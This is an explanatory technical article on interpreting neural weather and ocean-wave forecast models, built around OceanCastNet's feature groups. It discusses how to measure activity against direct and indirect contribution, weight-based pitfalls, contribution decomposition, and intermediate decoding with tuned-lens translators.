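# Components That Are Active but Contribute Little Directly to the Output of a Neural Forecast Model

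## The puzzle and the forecast model in which it was reported

A neural forecast model predicts quantities such as the weather or the state of the sea using a neural network trained on past records, whereas a conventional model solves equations of physics. Some parts of such a network appear to compute a great deal, judging by the size of their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), but contribute little directly to the forecast. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the clearest account of such a case in *A Glass-Box Framework for Interpreting Source-Term–Related Functional Modules*. They analysed OceanCastNet, a network that forecasts ocean waves worldwide, and found a slice of it with strong internal processing but only a modest direct contribution to the predicted wave height. They called this an "apparent contradiction" and proposed that the slice prepares a result that other parts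 of the network use.

If Zhang and colleagues are right, ranking a model's components by their direct contribution to the output will undervalue some that are essential to the forecast. Their preprint was still under review at *Geoscientific Model Development* in late June 2026, and their explanation is one of several that could account for the same figures.

### From input to forecast

The neural weather models GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather share a basic design, which Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026) describe in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*. OceanCastNet follows the same design. An encoder first turns physical fields, such as winds or wave heights, into a latent state, which is a long vector of numbers for each location. These numbers need not correspond to anything an instrument could measure. A processor then transforms the latent state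 in a series of blocks, and a decoder turns it back into physical quantities.

Each block computes an update and adds it to what was there before. With h(i) for the latent state that block i receives, and F_i for the function that block i applies, the rule is

h(i+1) = h(i) + F_i(h(i)).

Engineers call a network of this kind a residual network. GraphCast has 16 such blocks, ArchesWeather 32 and Aurora 48. OceanCastNet has 12, numbered 0 to 11, so the latent state that its decoder receives is, written out,

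h(12) = h(0) + F_0(h(0)) + F_1(h(1)) + … + F_11(h(11)).

Anything a block adds stays in this sum unless a later block subtracts it, so even an early block's output can reach the decoder directly. Every later block also receives that addition as part of its input, which may change what it adds. A component (any part of the network that an analyst can single out and change) can therefore affect the forecast both directly and through later blocks, and measuring one effect does not necessarily reveal anything about the other.

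Each pass through OceanCastNet advances the forecast by six hours. Longer forecasts use a rollout, in which the waves predicted by one pass become input to the next, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 passes. Wind data must come from outside the model at every pass, including the wind at the hour being forecast.

### OceanCastNet

OceanCastNet comes from earlier work by the same team, which reports that the model's skill is competitive with that of ECWAM, the wave model that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts runs operationally. The input is a stack of 12 maps, or channels, on a half-degree grid of 320 by 720 points. Six channels give the significant wave height (roughly the mean height of the highest third of the waves), mean period and mean direction, both now and six hours ago. The other six give the two components of the wind six hours ago, now and six hours ahead.

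The encoder cuts these maps into 40 rows of 90 patches, each covering 8 by 8 grid points. Each patch holds 12 × 8 × 8 = 768 numbers, which a linear map turns into a vector of 768 latent features. The network then adds a positional embedding, a second learned vector that depends only on the patch's place on the globe. When Zhang and colleagues passed the positional embedding alone through the decoder, coastlines appeared in the output, and the wave-height map even showed small archipelagos. Some of what reaches the decoder is therefore already in the latent state before the first block runs.

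The 768 features are divided into 8 feature groups of 96, numbered from 0. OceanCastNet descends from FourCastNet, a weather model, and both take their blocks from the Adaptive Fourier Neural Operator (AFNO), a design for image networks. *Adaptive Fourier Neural Operators* (Guibas, Mardani and colleagues, 2021) introduced this design and split the features into groups to save parameters. A full matrix that mixes all 768 features has 589,824 entries, while eight separate 96 by 96 matrices have 73,728 in total. The division was therefore fixed before training began, and any physical meaning a group has arose during training.

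Each block has two stages. The first is the Fourier filter, which moves information across the globe:

1. A Fourier transform turns the map of each feature into a set of waves of different lengths, the map's spatial frequencies.
2. A small two-layer network mixes the 96 features of a group at each frequency, with the same weights at every frequency and no exchange between groups.
3. A shrinkage step pulls all the resulting values towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero.
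4. The inverse transform returns the result to the map, and the filter adds its own input back.

The second stage is the channel MLP (multilayer perceptron, a plain network of two layers with a nonlinearity between them). It works on one patch at a time and takes in all 768 features, so it mixes the groups. The block therefore contains two small networks, one inside the Fourier filter and one after it, and this matters to anyone intervening in it. In *FourCastNet implementation different from paper*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, alexandre.szenicer had seen the second network in the code but missed the first, and suspected that the code departed from the published design.

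NVIDIA's *Source code for physicsnemo.models.afno.afno* shows two more details of the general AFNO code, though OceanCastNet's own code may differ. First, each of the two stages has its own residual connection, so a block adds the filter's output to the latent state and then adds the MLP's. F_i stands for both additions together. Second, a normalisation step before each stage rescales all the features of a patch jointly. A large change in one group therefore changes the scale of the other seven before they reach the filter, so the groups are slightly less separate in the first stage than the block-diagonal weights suggest.

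The decoder follows block 11 and is a single linear map. It converts the 768 features of a patch into the three outputs (wave height, period and direction) at each of the patch's 64 grid points, 192 numbers in all.

### Active filters, modest shares

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only on data had learned to divide its computation by physical process, as the standard physical wave models do. Those models keep a budget of wave energy, with a separate term for each process. Wind input is the energy that the wind passes to the waves. Dissipation is the energy that waves lose as their crests break into whitecaps and as swell slowly weakens. Wind-sea consists of waves that the local wind is still driving, and swell consists of waves that have travelled out of the wind that raised them.

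They first examined single features but could not interpret them. Feature 324, decoded by itself, gave a sparse map of mostly near-zero values with no clear physical meaning, and the decoder's weights showed no pattern across the 768 features. They then examined the 8 groups, since the filters already work group by group. At the encoder, the strongest connections in all eight groups come from the current wave height, followed by the current period, the coming east–west wind and the current wave direction. By this measure, at least, no group is specialized for wind at the encoder.

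They measured activity, meaning how much a group computes, in two ways, both based on the weights. The first measure sums the absolute weights of the Fourier filter for each group in each block. The second approximates the strength of connection from every group to every other by multiplying the channel MLP's two weight matrices together, leaving out the nonlinearity between them. To measure contribution, they isolated one group's values after a given block, passed them through the decoder, measured the size of the result, and normalised over the groups. This gave each group a contribution share after each of the 12 blocks. They called the decoded quantity "physical energy", a label that a referee found misleading in *Review of "A Glass-Box Framework for Interpreting Source-Term–Related Functional Modules"*.

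Group 3 is puzzling because its filters are active, with weights that rise slightly towards the later blocks and peak around blocks 9 to 11, yet its share of wave height stays at 12.9 to 13.0% throughout. Group 1 is similar. It has large filter weights in the later blocks and strong incoming connections from all the other groups in blocks 10 and 11, but its share is about 11.2% of wave height and 11.0% of period.

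Group 4 is the reverse. Its filter weights are low, lowest of all in blocks 10 and 11, yet its share of wave height grows from 15.7% to 17.5% over the 12 blocks and its share of period from 15.2% to 16.3%, the largest of any group for both outputs. It is quiet only by the first measure of activity, however. In the channel MLP, Group 4 has strong incoming connections from every other group, again most clearly in blocks 10 and 11. (For wave direction the shares are close to uniform and single out no group.)

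An even split among the eight groups would give each 12.5%, so Group 3's share is slightly above average and Group 1's is slightly below. "Modest" here means close to average, and Zhang and colleagues contrast these two groups with Group 4, whose final share of wave height is 1.4 times an even share.

Their reading of Group 4 follows from the residual sum. Group 4's filters barely alter it, yet it supplies much of the output, so it could be carrying something stable. They took it to be the model's store of climatology, geography and swell. They explained Group 3 differently, proposing that its role is "not to be the final output" but to work out the growth of wind-sea, which the network then combines with what the other groups hold. In the terms of the physical models, Group 3 would be the wind input and Group 1, based on the same pattern of evidence, would be a balancing part that corresponds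 to dissipation. They then tested these roles by removing groups and varying the wind, and they regard the results as confirmation.

The architecture permits such a hand-over but leaves few opportunities for one late in the network. Apart from the shared normalisation, groups exchange information only in the channel MLPs. What Group 3's filter adds in block 9 can still pass through three of these, in blocks 9, 10 and 11, but what it adds in block 11 can pass through only one. Groups 1 and 4 have their strong incoming connections in blocks 10 and 11, which fits the hypothesis. But the weights show only that a connection exists and roughly how strong it is, not what passed along it in any forecast or whether that had to do with wind.

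### Direct, total and indirect effect

If the hypothesis is right, Group 3 affects the output more than its share indicates, because part of its influence passes through other components. Stating this precisely requires three quantities, which are easy to write down because OceanCastNet's decoder is linear.

Let h_g(i) be the 96 features of group g in the state h(i), and let W be the decoder's matrix, cut into eight slices W_0 to W_7, one for each group. The output y for a patch is then

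y = W_0 h_0(12) + W_1 h_1(12) + … + W_7 h_7(12).

Each term is the direct contribution of one group. The eight terms sum exactly to the forecast if the decoder has no constant term and no normalisation step before it, as in NVIDIA's code. A constant term would add a remainder that belongs to no group. A normalisation step would be a bigger problem, because each group's term would then depend on the size of all the others. The contribution share of group g is the size of its term divided by the sum of the sizes of all eight terms.

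Now alter group g at some depth i, for instance by setting it to zero, and mark the altered values with a prime. Recompute everything that comes after. The total effect is the whole change in the output:

total effect = y′ − y.

For the direct effect, make the same alteration but hold every later update at its original value. The residual sum then carries the alteration unchanged to the decoder, and the output moves by

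direct effect = W_g (h_g′(i) − h_g(i)).

The indirect effect is the total effect minus the direct effect. With a linear decoder it comes to

indirect effect = W × the sum, over blocks j = i to 11, of [F_j(h′(j)) − F_j(h(j))].

It is the change in the later blocks' output caused by the change in the group, to the extent that the decoder passes that change on. This includes changes in what those blocks write back into group g itself.

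A network small enough to work out by hand shows how much a component's direct contribution can differ from its total effect. Suppose the network has two groups of one number each, a = 2 and b = 5, and a single remaining block, which adds 3a to b. The block leaves a at 2 and raises b to 11. The decoder computes 0.5a + b, which gives 1 + 11 = 12, so the direct contribution of a is 1, or about 8% of the output. Setting a to zero before the block leaves b at 5 and reduces the output by more than half, from 12 to 5. The total effect is −7, of which −1 is direct and −6 is indirect.

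The mismatch can also run the other way, with the output staying the same when a component with a visible share is removed. If the block adds −0.5a to b instead, b ends at 4 and the output is 1 + 4 = 5. Without a, b stays at 5 and the output is still 5, because the direct effect of −1 and the indirect effect of +1 cancel.

In both versions, setting a to zero *after* the block changes the output by −1, because no later computation remains. Likewise, no blocks follow h(12) in OceanCastNet, so every group's indirect effect there is zero by construction, whatever the group did earlier. The exact split into eight terms fully describes how the decoder assembles the forecast from the final latent state, but not how the groups came to hold their values. If Group 3 computed the wind-sea in block 9 and a channel MLP copied the result into Group 4, the split would attribute it to Group 4. A share of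 13% is therefore compatible with either a large or a small total effect of Group 3 on wave height.

In a rollout, a change can also affect the forecast through later passes. All three definitions apply to a single six-hour pass, but the altered wave field from that pass becomes part of the input to the next, where it reaches every group through the encoder. By the end of a ten-day forecast, a change made in the first pass has gone through the whole network 39 more times.

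## Checking what the activity and contribution figures measure

The puzzle about Group 3 comes from comparing a large sum of filter weights with a modest share of the decoded wave height. It needs an explanation only if the weights measure how much the group computes, the share is low, and both figures describe the same part of the network. The published figures leave all three uncertain.

### Weight size

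Zhang and colleagues describe the summed weights as a direct measure of the "gain" the filter applies to each feature group. This would be reasonable for a single linear layer, where doubling the weights doubles the output. But the Fourier filter has two layers with a nonlinearity between them, and such a network can perform the same computation with very different weight sizes.

A ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A hidden unit that uses ReLU, with an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, computes 3 × ReLU(2x), which is 6x when x is positive and zero otherwise. With weights of 20 and 0.3, it computes 0.3 × ReLU(20x), which is the same function, but the sum of the weights rises from 5 to 20.3. In general, multiplying the incoming weights and the bias by any positive factor α and dividing the outgoing weights by α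 leaves the network's output unchanged, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z).

The argument also applies to the AFNO filter. In Guibas and colleagues' design, the ReLU sits between the two weight matrices and the shrinkage step comes after the second, so α cancels before the shrinkage step. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes the same two-layer network with a ReLU. The filter's weights are complex numbers, but NVIDIA's code applies the ReLU to the real and imaginary parts separately, so a positive factor passes through both.

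The problem may be smaller than the example suggests. Zhang and colleagues plot the two layers separately, and rescaling cannot raise both, so a group that stands out in both plots probably does have a stronger filter. Many training procedures also include weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 13 for the weights 2 and 3 but about 400 for 20 and 0.3, so weight decay would push training away from the second pair. Even then, small differences, such as the slight rise in Group 3's weights towards the later blocks, are hard to interpret. A simple fix is to multiply each hidden unit's total incoming weight by its total outgoing weight and then add up the products. This gives 6 for both versions of the unit above.

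No measure based on weights can show how much of the filter's result survives the shrinkage. That step replaces each value x by

S(x) = sign(x) × max(|x| − λ, 0),

where λ is a fixed threshold. Guibas and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.01. At that setting 0.008 becomes zero, 0.012 becomes 0.002 and 0.5 becomes 0.49, so weak values lose nearly everything and strong ones almost nothing. The *Lecture notes* justify the step by pointing out that images have most of their energy in the low frequencies. OceanCastNet's 40 by 90 map of patches gives 40 × 46 = 1,840 complex values per feature after the transform, and the filter applies the same weights to all of them. Two filters with equal weights could therefore alter very different numbers of frequencies, depending on what reaches them.

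The matrix product that Zhang and colleagues use for the channel MLP avoids the rescaling problem (2 × 3 and 20 × 0.3 are both 6), but leaving out the nonlinearity can hide a connection completely. Suppose one hidden unit receives x and another receives −x, and both have an outgoing weight of 1. With ReLUs, the pair computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which is |x|. The product of the weights is 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so the method would show no connection. OceanCastNet's channel MLP uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, and the same pair would then compute something close to |x| except near zero. This gap is especially serious for a wave model, because the model receives the wind as east–west and north–south components, while wave growth depends on wind speed regardless of direction. A channel MLP that turned a wind component into a speed could rely heavily on such pairs.

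*Review of "A Glass-Box Framework for Interpreting Source-Term–Related Functional Modules"* also treats heatmaps of weight magnitudes as weak evidence by themselves, and suggests moving the purely diagnostic ones to the supporting information.

### Activity in a running model

A model's weights are the same for every input, so to find out what a component does in a given forecast, an analyst has to run the model and record its internal values. The simplest measure of these values is activation size, for instance the square root of the sum of a component's squared values.

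Tempest, Beylich and Craig (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, use activation size to decide which parts of GraphCast to look at. The user circles a weather feature on a world map. The tool selects the latent channels (their term for single entries of the latent state) with the strongest activation inside the circle, 15 out of 512 in the published examples, and maps them over the globe. It also offers principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of channels that vary most, and cosine similarity, which compares the latent state at one place with that at every other. Some such selection is unavoidable, since a single six-hour step of the small version of GraphCast produces 83,902,464 latent values.

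In one case study, the leading combination of channels showed a band of alternating signs that followed the troughs of low pressure across the northern mid-latitudes. In another, it resembled the map of humidity. This evidence is qualitative, and Tempest and colleagues offer it as a source of hypotheses for later quantitative work. They did not alter any channel to see whether the forecast changed. Channel 360 was prominent in the trough pattern, but it was also often strongly active over most of Africa, which they could not explain. The size of those African values does not show whether the later computation depends heavily on them or ignores them.

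Activation size also fails to distinguish what a component has just computed from what it has held since an earlier block. When Tempest and colleagues compared three leading channels at processor steps 4 and 16, the maps hardly differed. Much of the activation at step 16 may therefore date from step 4 or before. (They had first converted the step 4 values to the coordinates of the last step, which could account for some of the likeness.)

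An analyst can exclude information that stays constant across inputs by computing the variance of each value at a fixed place over many dates. OceanCastNet's positional embedding is the same in every forecast, so it adds to activation size but not to this variance. A group that mostly stored geography would rank high by activation size and low by variance.

The measure closest to the idea of "how much a component computes" is the size of its update, meaning the difference between a group's values before and after a stage. The analyst should record it separately for the Fourier filter and the channel MLP. Even then, the filter's update needs some care, because in NVIDIA's code it includes the input that the filter adds back to its result. With n for the group's values after normalisation and f for the part that uses the weights, the filter's update to the group is

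n + f(n).

Even if every weight and bias in the filter were zero, the update would still be n, which is roughly a rescaled copy of the group's existing values. If OceanCastNet follows NVIDIA's code, the filter stage would therefore tend to enlarge Group 4's pattern in every block. In that case, Zhang and colleagues may be right that the group carries a stable pattern but wrong that its filters barely alter it. The analyst can separate rescaling from new content by splitting each update into a part parallel to the group's existing values and a remainder.

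### Activation and contribution in image networks

Even a good measure of activity does not show whether the output depends on that activity. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured how far activity and contribution differ in networks that classify images. Their method, CODEC, calculates each hidden unit's contribution to one chosen output number, such as the network's score for its top class. In the simplest version, the contribution is the unit's activation h multiplied by the sensitivity of the output y to it, h × ∂y/∂h. A very active unit therefore contributes zero if the output is not sensitive to it, and a negative amount if it lowers the score.

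The sensitivity can change as the activation grows. For their main results Melander and colleagues therefore used Integrated Gradients, which adds up the contribution in small steps along a path from a baseline to the actual input:

C = ∫ (∂y/∂h) dh.

Over a complete layer, these contributions add up to the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the baseline.

The sensitivity ∂y/∂h covers every route from the unit to the output, so at an early layer C includes effects that reach the output through other components and is not the same as a direct contribution. At the last layer of a network like OceanCastNet, the decoder is linear and the sensitivity is the decoder's weight, so C is the direct contribution measured from the baseline. If Group 3 did prepare a result for other groups, its C should be large in the middle of the network and smaller at the end.

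The main experiment used ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which fall into 1,000 classes. Each channel in ResNet-50 is one feature detector applied across the whole image. At every layer examined, the contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than the activations were. The ReLUs prevented negative activations, but contributions could be negative, and some strongly active units contributed negatively to the predicted class. In the early layers, a channel with large positive contributions at some positions in an image usually had large negative ones at others. This link weakened in later layers.

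The researchers then trained two sparse autoencoders, one on the contributions and one on the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild data from a small number of recurring patterns, called modes. They used these modes to choose which channels to remove from ResNet-50. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two contribution modes that best matched the class, greatly reduced accuracy on that class but had little effect on other classes. Over a sample of classes, contribution modes identified the necessary channels more reliably than activation modes did, and fewer removals were enough. This advantage does not come from a better fit, because the autoencoders rebuilt the contributions and the activations about equally well (average R² of 0.85 and 0.84).

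The study's second network, the vision transformer ViT-B, is closer to OceanCastNet. It has 12 blocks that add their updates to a latent state of 768 features. In the deeper half of ViT-B, removing the features identified by an activation mode did more damage to *other* classes than to the class the mode matched. Melander and colleagues conclude that the most active features had come to suppress the classes they represented. Yet the activation modes correlated more closely with the classes than the contribution modes did. The samples were small (six trials per layer, each with ten target classes and ten images per class), and removal worked less well overall than in ResNet-50. The result is still a reason not to infer a group's role from how closely its activity resembles a physical field. A group could follow the wind closely and have little effect on wave height, or the opposite of the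 expected effect.

Applying CODEC to a forecast model requires choosing a single output number, such as the mean wave height within a storm, and a baseline, such as a calm sea. The contributions add up to the change in output only over a set of components that no information can bypass. They do not add up inside a block of ViT-B, because the latent state can bypass the block's inner layers. In OceanCastNet, the eight groups at the end of a block form such a set, but the hidden units of a Fourier filter do not. The computing time is moderate. For 16 layers of ResNet-50 and all 50,000 images, Integrated Gradients took about 4.1 hours on one graphics processor, and a simple product of activation and gradient took 1.3 hours.

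### How low a share is

Group 3's share of wave height is slightly above the even share of 12.5%. Groups 1, 3 and 4 together supply 41.7%, which leaves 58.3% for the other five groups, or 11.7% each on average. Group 3 therefore contributes more than the average of those five, which were not considered puzzling. Group 1 is a better example of the mismatch between activity and contribution, because it supplies 11.2%, or 0.9 times an even share.

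Whether 11.2% is meaningfully below 12.5% depends on how much the shares would vary by chance. Each group pools 96 features, which evens out their differences, so an arbitrary division of the features might also produce eight similar shares. The analyst can check this by randomly dividing the 768 features into eight groups of 96, computing the shares, and repeating this many times. If random groups often come out near 11%, Group 1's share needs no explanation. Melander and colleagues ran a similar control on ViT-B's attention heads, which are fixed slices of features much like OceanCastNet's groups. Contributions were slightly more concentrated in the real heads than in random groupings, but the difference was well within the variation from image to image. They concluded that the heads were barely specialized.

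The shares also depend on how one measures the size of a decoded map. Zhang and colleagues give no formula for theirs, and the referee asked them to describe the normalisation more explicitly. Their term, "physical energy", suggests a sum of squares. If that is what they used, Group 4's wave-height term is typically about 16% larger than Group 3's, whereas a sum of absolute values would make it 35% larger. Their code and weights are public on the archive Zenodo, so anyone can settle the matter. Three further details deserve a check:

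- **Land.** The training loss ignored land, so whatever the decoder produces there is arbitrary and should not count towards a share.
- **Latitude.** At 60° a grid cell covers half the area of a cell at the equator. Without a correction, a share gives too much weight to high latitudes.
- **A constant in the decoder.** If the decoder has one, and the analyst passes each group through it separately, the constant enters all eight results and pushes every share towards 12.5%.

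Shares are relative, so they also do not show changes common to all the groups. If all eight terms doubled in size, every share would stay the same.

### Signs and constant terms

Shares based on absolute values ignore the sign of each term, which can mislead when terms cancel. Suppose three components contribute +10, −9 and +1 to an output of 2. The absolute values sum to 20, so the shares are 50%, 45% and 5%. The last component looks negligible, yet its contribution equals half of the output. Its share would be even smaller, about 0.5%, if squares were used instead. Signed shares, each term divided by the output, would be 500%, −450% and 50%. These sum to 100%, but they grow without limit as the output approaches zero, so they are unreliable when the terms nearly cancel.

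It is safer to give the signed terms in metres, together with a measure of cancellation:

|sum of the terms| / sum of their sizes.

This ratio is 1 when all the terms have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely. In the example it is 2/20 = 0.1, a warning that the shares are a poor guide to the output. It also matters whether the size is taken before or after averaging. A group that adds a metre in the storm tracks and subtracts a metre over an equal area of the tropics has a global mean of zero, so averaging first would give it a contribution of zero. Melander and colleagues avoided this in their analysis of signs by separating positive from negative contributions at each position before adding them.

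Zhang and colleagues may not have used the same measure throughout. In an experiment with uniform winds, they describe Group 3's contribution to wave height as near zero "or even negative" in light winds and above 35% at its peak. A share calculated from magnitudes cannot be negative, so that experiment must have used a signed quantity, and its percentages may not be comparable with the 13% in the puzzle.

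A large share may also consist of something that never changes. Suppose one group contributes 2 metres to the wave height at a certain place every day, and another contributes +0.5 metres on half the days and −0.5 metres on the rest. By average size their shares are 80% and 20%, but the second group accounts for every difference between one day's forecast and the next. If Group 4 stores climatology, as Zhang and colleagues believe, its lead over Group 3 could be partly of this kind. A share of the variance would show it. With c for a group's term and y for the output at one place over many dates, that share is

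Cov(c, y) / Var(y),

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. The eight values add up to 1, because the eight terms add up to the output (apart from any constant, which has no variance). In the example they are 0 for the first group and 1 for the second. A negative value means that the group tends to offset the variation in the forecast.

### A group as a storage slot and as a computation

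In OceanCastNet, a feature group is both a set of 96 positions in the latent state, which the decoder reads through one slice of its matrix, and the small network in each Fourier filter that operates on those positions. The filter weights describe the network, whereas the contribution share describes the final contents of the positions. The two can differ because the channel MLP in each block reads from and writes to the positions of all eight groups.

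Suppose that Group 4's slot holds 1 metre of swell and Group 3's slot is empty. Group 3's filter calculates that the wind will add 2 metres of waves and writes this amount to its own slot. The channel MLP then moves 1.8 metres of it to Group 4's slot. The decoder adds the 0.2 metres left in Group 3's slot to the 2.8 metres now in Group 4's, for a total of 3 metres. Group 3's share is 7%, although its filter produced two thirds of the wave height.

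Conversely, even a large share for Group 1 may be weak evidence of what its own filters contribute. Zhang and colleagues found strong incoming connections to the group in the last two blocks, which suggests that channel MLPs produced a good part of what its slot holds at the end.

The residual sum makes it possible to separate what a slot holds according to which part of the network wrote it. For a given group, let A(i) be what the Fourier filter adds to its slot in block i, and M(i) what the channel MLP adds. The slot's final contents are its starting value plus all of these:

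h(12) = h(0) + A(0) + M(0) + A(1) + M(1) + … + A(11) + M(11).

The decoder is linear, so applying it to each of the 25 terms separately gives results that add up to the group's direct contribution. In the example, sorting the terms by source would attribute 1 metre to the starting values and 2 metres to Group 3's filter. The channel MLP would have a net contribution of zero, because it subtracted 1.8 metres from one slot and added the same amount to another.

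Sorting by writer also has limits. If the channel MLP had copied the 1.8 metres without removing them from Group 3's slot, or had combined them with something else, this method would credit the MLP with what it wrote, and the sum would not show which group had supplied the input. But it would compare the size of a filter's update with the part of the output that the decoder reads from that same update. A filter with large updates and a small decoded total would be a much clearer case of the mismatch than one with large weights and an average share.

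### Measures to report

An analyst who claims that a component is active but contributes little directly should report the following for all the components, computed on the same set of forecasts:

1. The size of the update from each stage in each block, with the part that only rescales existing values kept separate. If weight sizes appear as well, they should be in a form that rescaling cannot change.
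2. The variance of the component's values over many dates at fixed places.
3. The signed direct contribution in physical units, over the ocean only and weighted by area, along with the measure of cancellation.
4. The contribution share with its exact formula, next to the even share and the range of shares for random groups of the same size.
5. The share of the variance in the forecast.
6. The direct contribution sorted by writer: starting values, Fourier filters and channel MLPs.

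## Decoding a contribution before the last layer

OceanCastNet's decoder was trained to convert the latent state after the twelfth block, h(12), into a wave forecast. Zhang and colleagues also applied it to the state after each of the eleven earlier blocks to track how each feature group's share changes with depth. An earlier state may already contain the same information as h(12), but in a form that the decoder can't use. A component in an early or middle block can therefore look unimportant even if the forecast depends on what it computes.

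Suppose the latent state consists of two numbers, p and q, and the decoder outputs q. Block 4 calculates that the waves will be 3 metres high and writes 3 into p. Block 9 moves the 3 from p to q. Decoding the state after any block from 4 to 8 gives 0 metres, and decoding it after block 9 gives 3. By this measure, block 9 contributes all 3 metres, although it only moved the number that block 4 calculated.

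The 0 is the right answer to one question. Because OceanCastNet's decoder is linear, the forecast is

y = W h(i) + W × the sum of the updates from blocks i to 11,

so W h(i) is exactly what the decoder takes from the state at depth i by the direct route. It does not measure how much of the forecast the network has already worked out by then, which requires a decoder suited to depth i. The distinction matters for Group 3, because a later change of form counts as an indirect effect. A group could have a low direct contribution and a large indirect effect merely because later blocks rewrote its result, without any other group using that result in a further calculation.

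### The logit lens and the tuned lens

Researchers first met this problem in language models, which predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The logit lens, a method from 2020, passes the latent state after some layer directly to the model's final decoder, skipping the remaining layers. The decoder then gives every token a score, or logit. In GPT-2, the resulting predictions approached the final one fairly steadily from layer to layer. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the method failed on several other models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half of the layers was often the token the model had just received.

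Even where the predictions were plausible, they systematically favoured some tokens. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was 4 or 5 bits in most layers, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how much one probability distribution differs from another. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues give two causes. The first is that the updates from the skipped layers may not average to zero, so leaving them out can remove a constant that the decoder relies on. The second is representational drift, in which the same feature has different directions in the latent space at different depths. A residual network does not force a feature to keep its direction, although the residual sum makes abrupt changes less likely.

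Their remedy, the tuned lens, corrects both with a translator, which multiplies the latent state by a matrix and adds a constant vector before decoding. They trained one translator for each layer to minimize the KL divergence between the decoded prediction and the model's own final prediction, leaving the model unchanged. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, the translated predictions were much more accurate and less biased than those of the logit lens. Training a translator to predict the correct next token could instead teach it facts that the model never used, which training on the model's own output does not reward.

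### Translators for weather models

Beylich and colleagues adapted the tuned lens to GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather and called the result intermediate decoding. For a model with L blocks, the translator at depth i estimates the final latent state as

ĥ(L) = T_i h(i) + b_i,

and the model's own decoder then turns this estimate into weather. (They write W for the matrix T, but W already stands for OceanCastNet's decoder.) The constant b_i makes up for the average of the missing updates, and T_i changes the directions. In the example with p and q, T would move p into q, and decoding would give 3 metres from block 4 onwards.

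The translators were trained on latent states stored while running each model through the year 2020. For GraphCast, this gave 1,170 forecasts for training and 292 for validation. Each translator's matrix initially left the state unchanged, and training minimised the mean squared difference between the translated state and the final latent state. Each translator uses the same matrix everywhere on the globe, so it cannot exchange information between places. Most GraphCast translators were close to their best performance after about five passes through the data.

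Decoding Aurora and ArchesWeather took more care because both models change resolution partway through and have skip connections, which carry an early state past many blocks to a later point. Beylich and colleagues used up to three translators in sequence and kept the model's own resolution changes and skip connections between them. A single translator straight to the final state performed worse because it lost the fine detail that the skip connections supply.

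### Measuring drift with covariances

One way to check for drift is to compare covariance matrices, which record how far each pair of latent channels varies together. Beylich and colleagues computed such a matrix at every mesh point from a year of forecasts and averaged over the globe to get one matrix C_i for each depth. They then compared depths using the Frobenius cosine similarity,

S_ij = ⟨C_i, C_j⟩ / (‖C_i‖ ‖C_j‖),

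where ⟨C_i, C_j⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖C‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If two uncorrelated channels have variances of 4 and 1 at one depth and have swapped places at another, the similarity is (4 × 1 + 1 × 4)/17, or 0.47. A translator that swaps them back raises it to 1.

Without translators, the similarity between two states in GraphCast fell gradually as the number of blocks between them grew. In the other two models, it also dropped sharply wherever the resolution changed. With translators, the matrices became much more alike, though less so in ArchesWeather. Beylich and colleagues infer that most of the drift is a change in direction, not in what the model represents. They attribute the remaining difference to the model forming its forecast.

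The comparison alone cannot establish this. Some of the alignment is inevitable, because training pushes every translated state towards the same target. A few directions with high variance can also dominate the score, as Beylich and colleagues acknowledge. For example, two uncorrelated channels might have variances of 100 and 1 at one depth, with the second channel constant at another depth. The similarity would still be 0.99995, even if only the second channel held information about fronts. In Pythia 12B, Belrose and colleagues had to remove two such dominant dimensions before the gradual drift became visible.

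Two states can have identical covariance matrices and still contain unrelated information, because each matrix describes only one depth. The translator's error on forecasts it was not trained on is a more direct check. An analyst should report this error separately for each output variable, as the fraction of the final variance that the translated state does not reproduce.

### The forecast at each depth

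Beylich and colleagues decoded the states of 48 forecasts, taken at four times of day on the 10th of each month of 2020. In all three models, direct decoding gave a substantially higher loss than translated decoding at every depth before the last. The last depth needs no translation. The direct decodings also showed traces of the model's mesh or processing windows, and impossibly large values for some variables, particularly at early depths.

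To make the errors comparable, they divided the mean squared error of each decoded forecast by that of persistence, a forecast that the weather will not change. The table gives this ratio before any processor block has run, along with the typical size of the changes the models make at the start and end.

| Model | Blocks | Error before the first block, as a share of persistence (most variables) | Mean wavenumber of changes in 500 hPa geopotential, first to last | Mean wavenumber of changes in 10 m east–west wind, first to last |
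|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | 16 | about 30–70% | 13 to 71 | 50 to 69 |
| Aurora | 48 | 50–85% | 27 to 107 | 72 to 357 |
| ArchesWeather | 32 | 60–80% | 12 to 25 | 18 to 37 |

The encoder and decoder do more than convert between physical and latent quantities. Together they reduce the error by more than any single block does later. The 500 hPa geopotential describes the height of a pressure surface in the middle of the atmosphere. In GraphCast, the change in this quantity predicted without any blocks had a correlation of 0.82 with the change predicted by the whole model. The correlation was 0.61 in each of the other two models. LMU Munich's *Improved interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding* (2025) shows an example from 1 April 2020 in which GraphCast without its blocks produces sensible changes along the large atmospheric waves of the Southern Hemisphere.

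However, these figures describe the encoder, translator and decoder together. The translator was trained to predict a state that all the blocks had processed, so it may have learned a simple forecasting rule of its own. The models receive the weather at two times, and a translator could extend the recent trend because that is a linear operation. The translator probably does more than extend the trend, since the decoded patterns lay downstream of the most recent observed changes. Still, the published error ratios do not separate what the encoder had already predicted from what the translator added.

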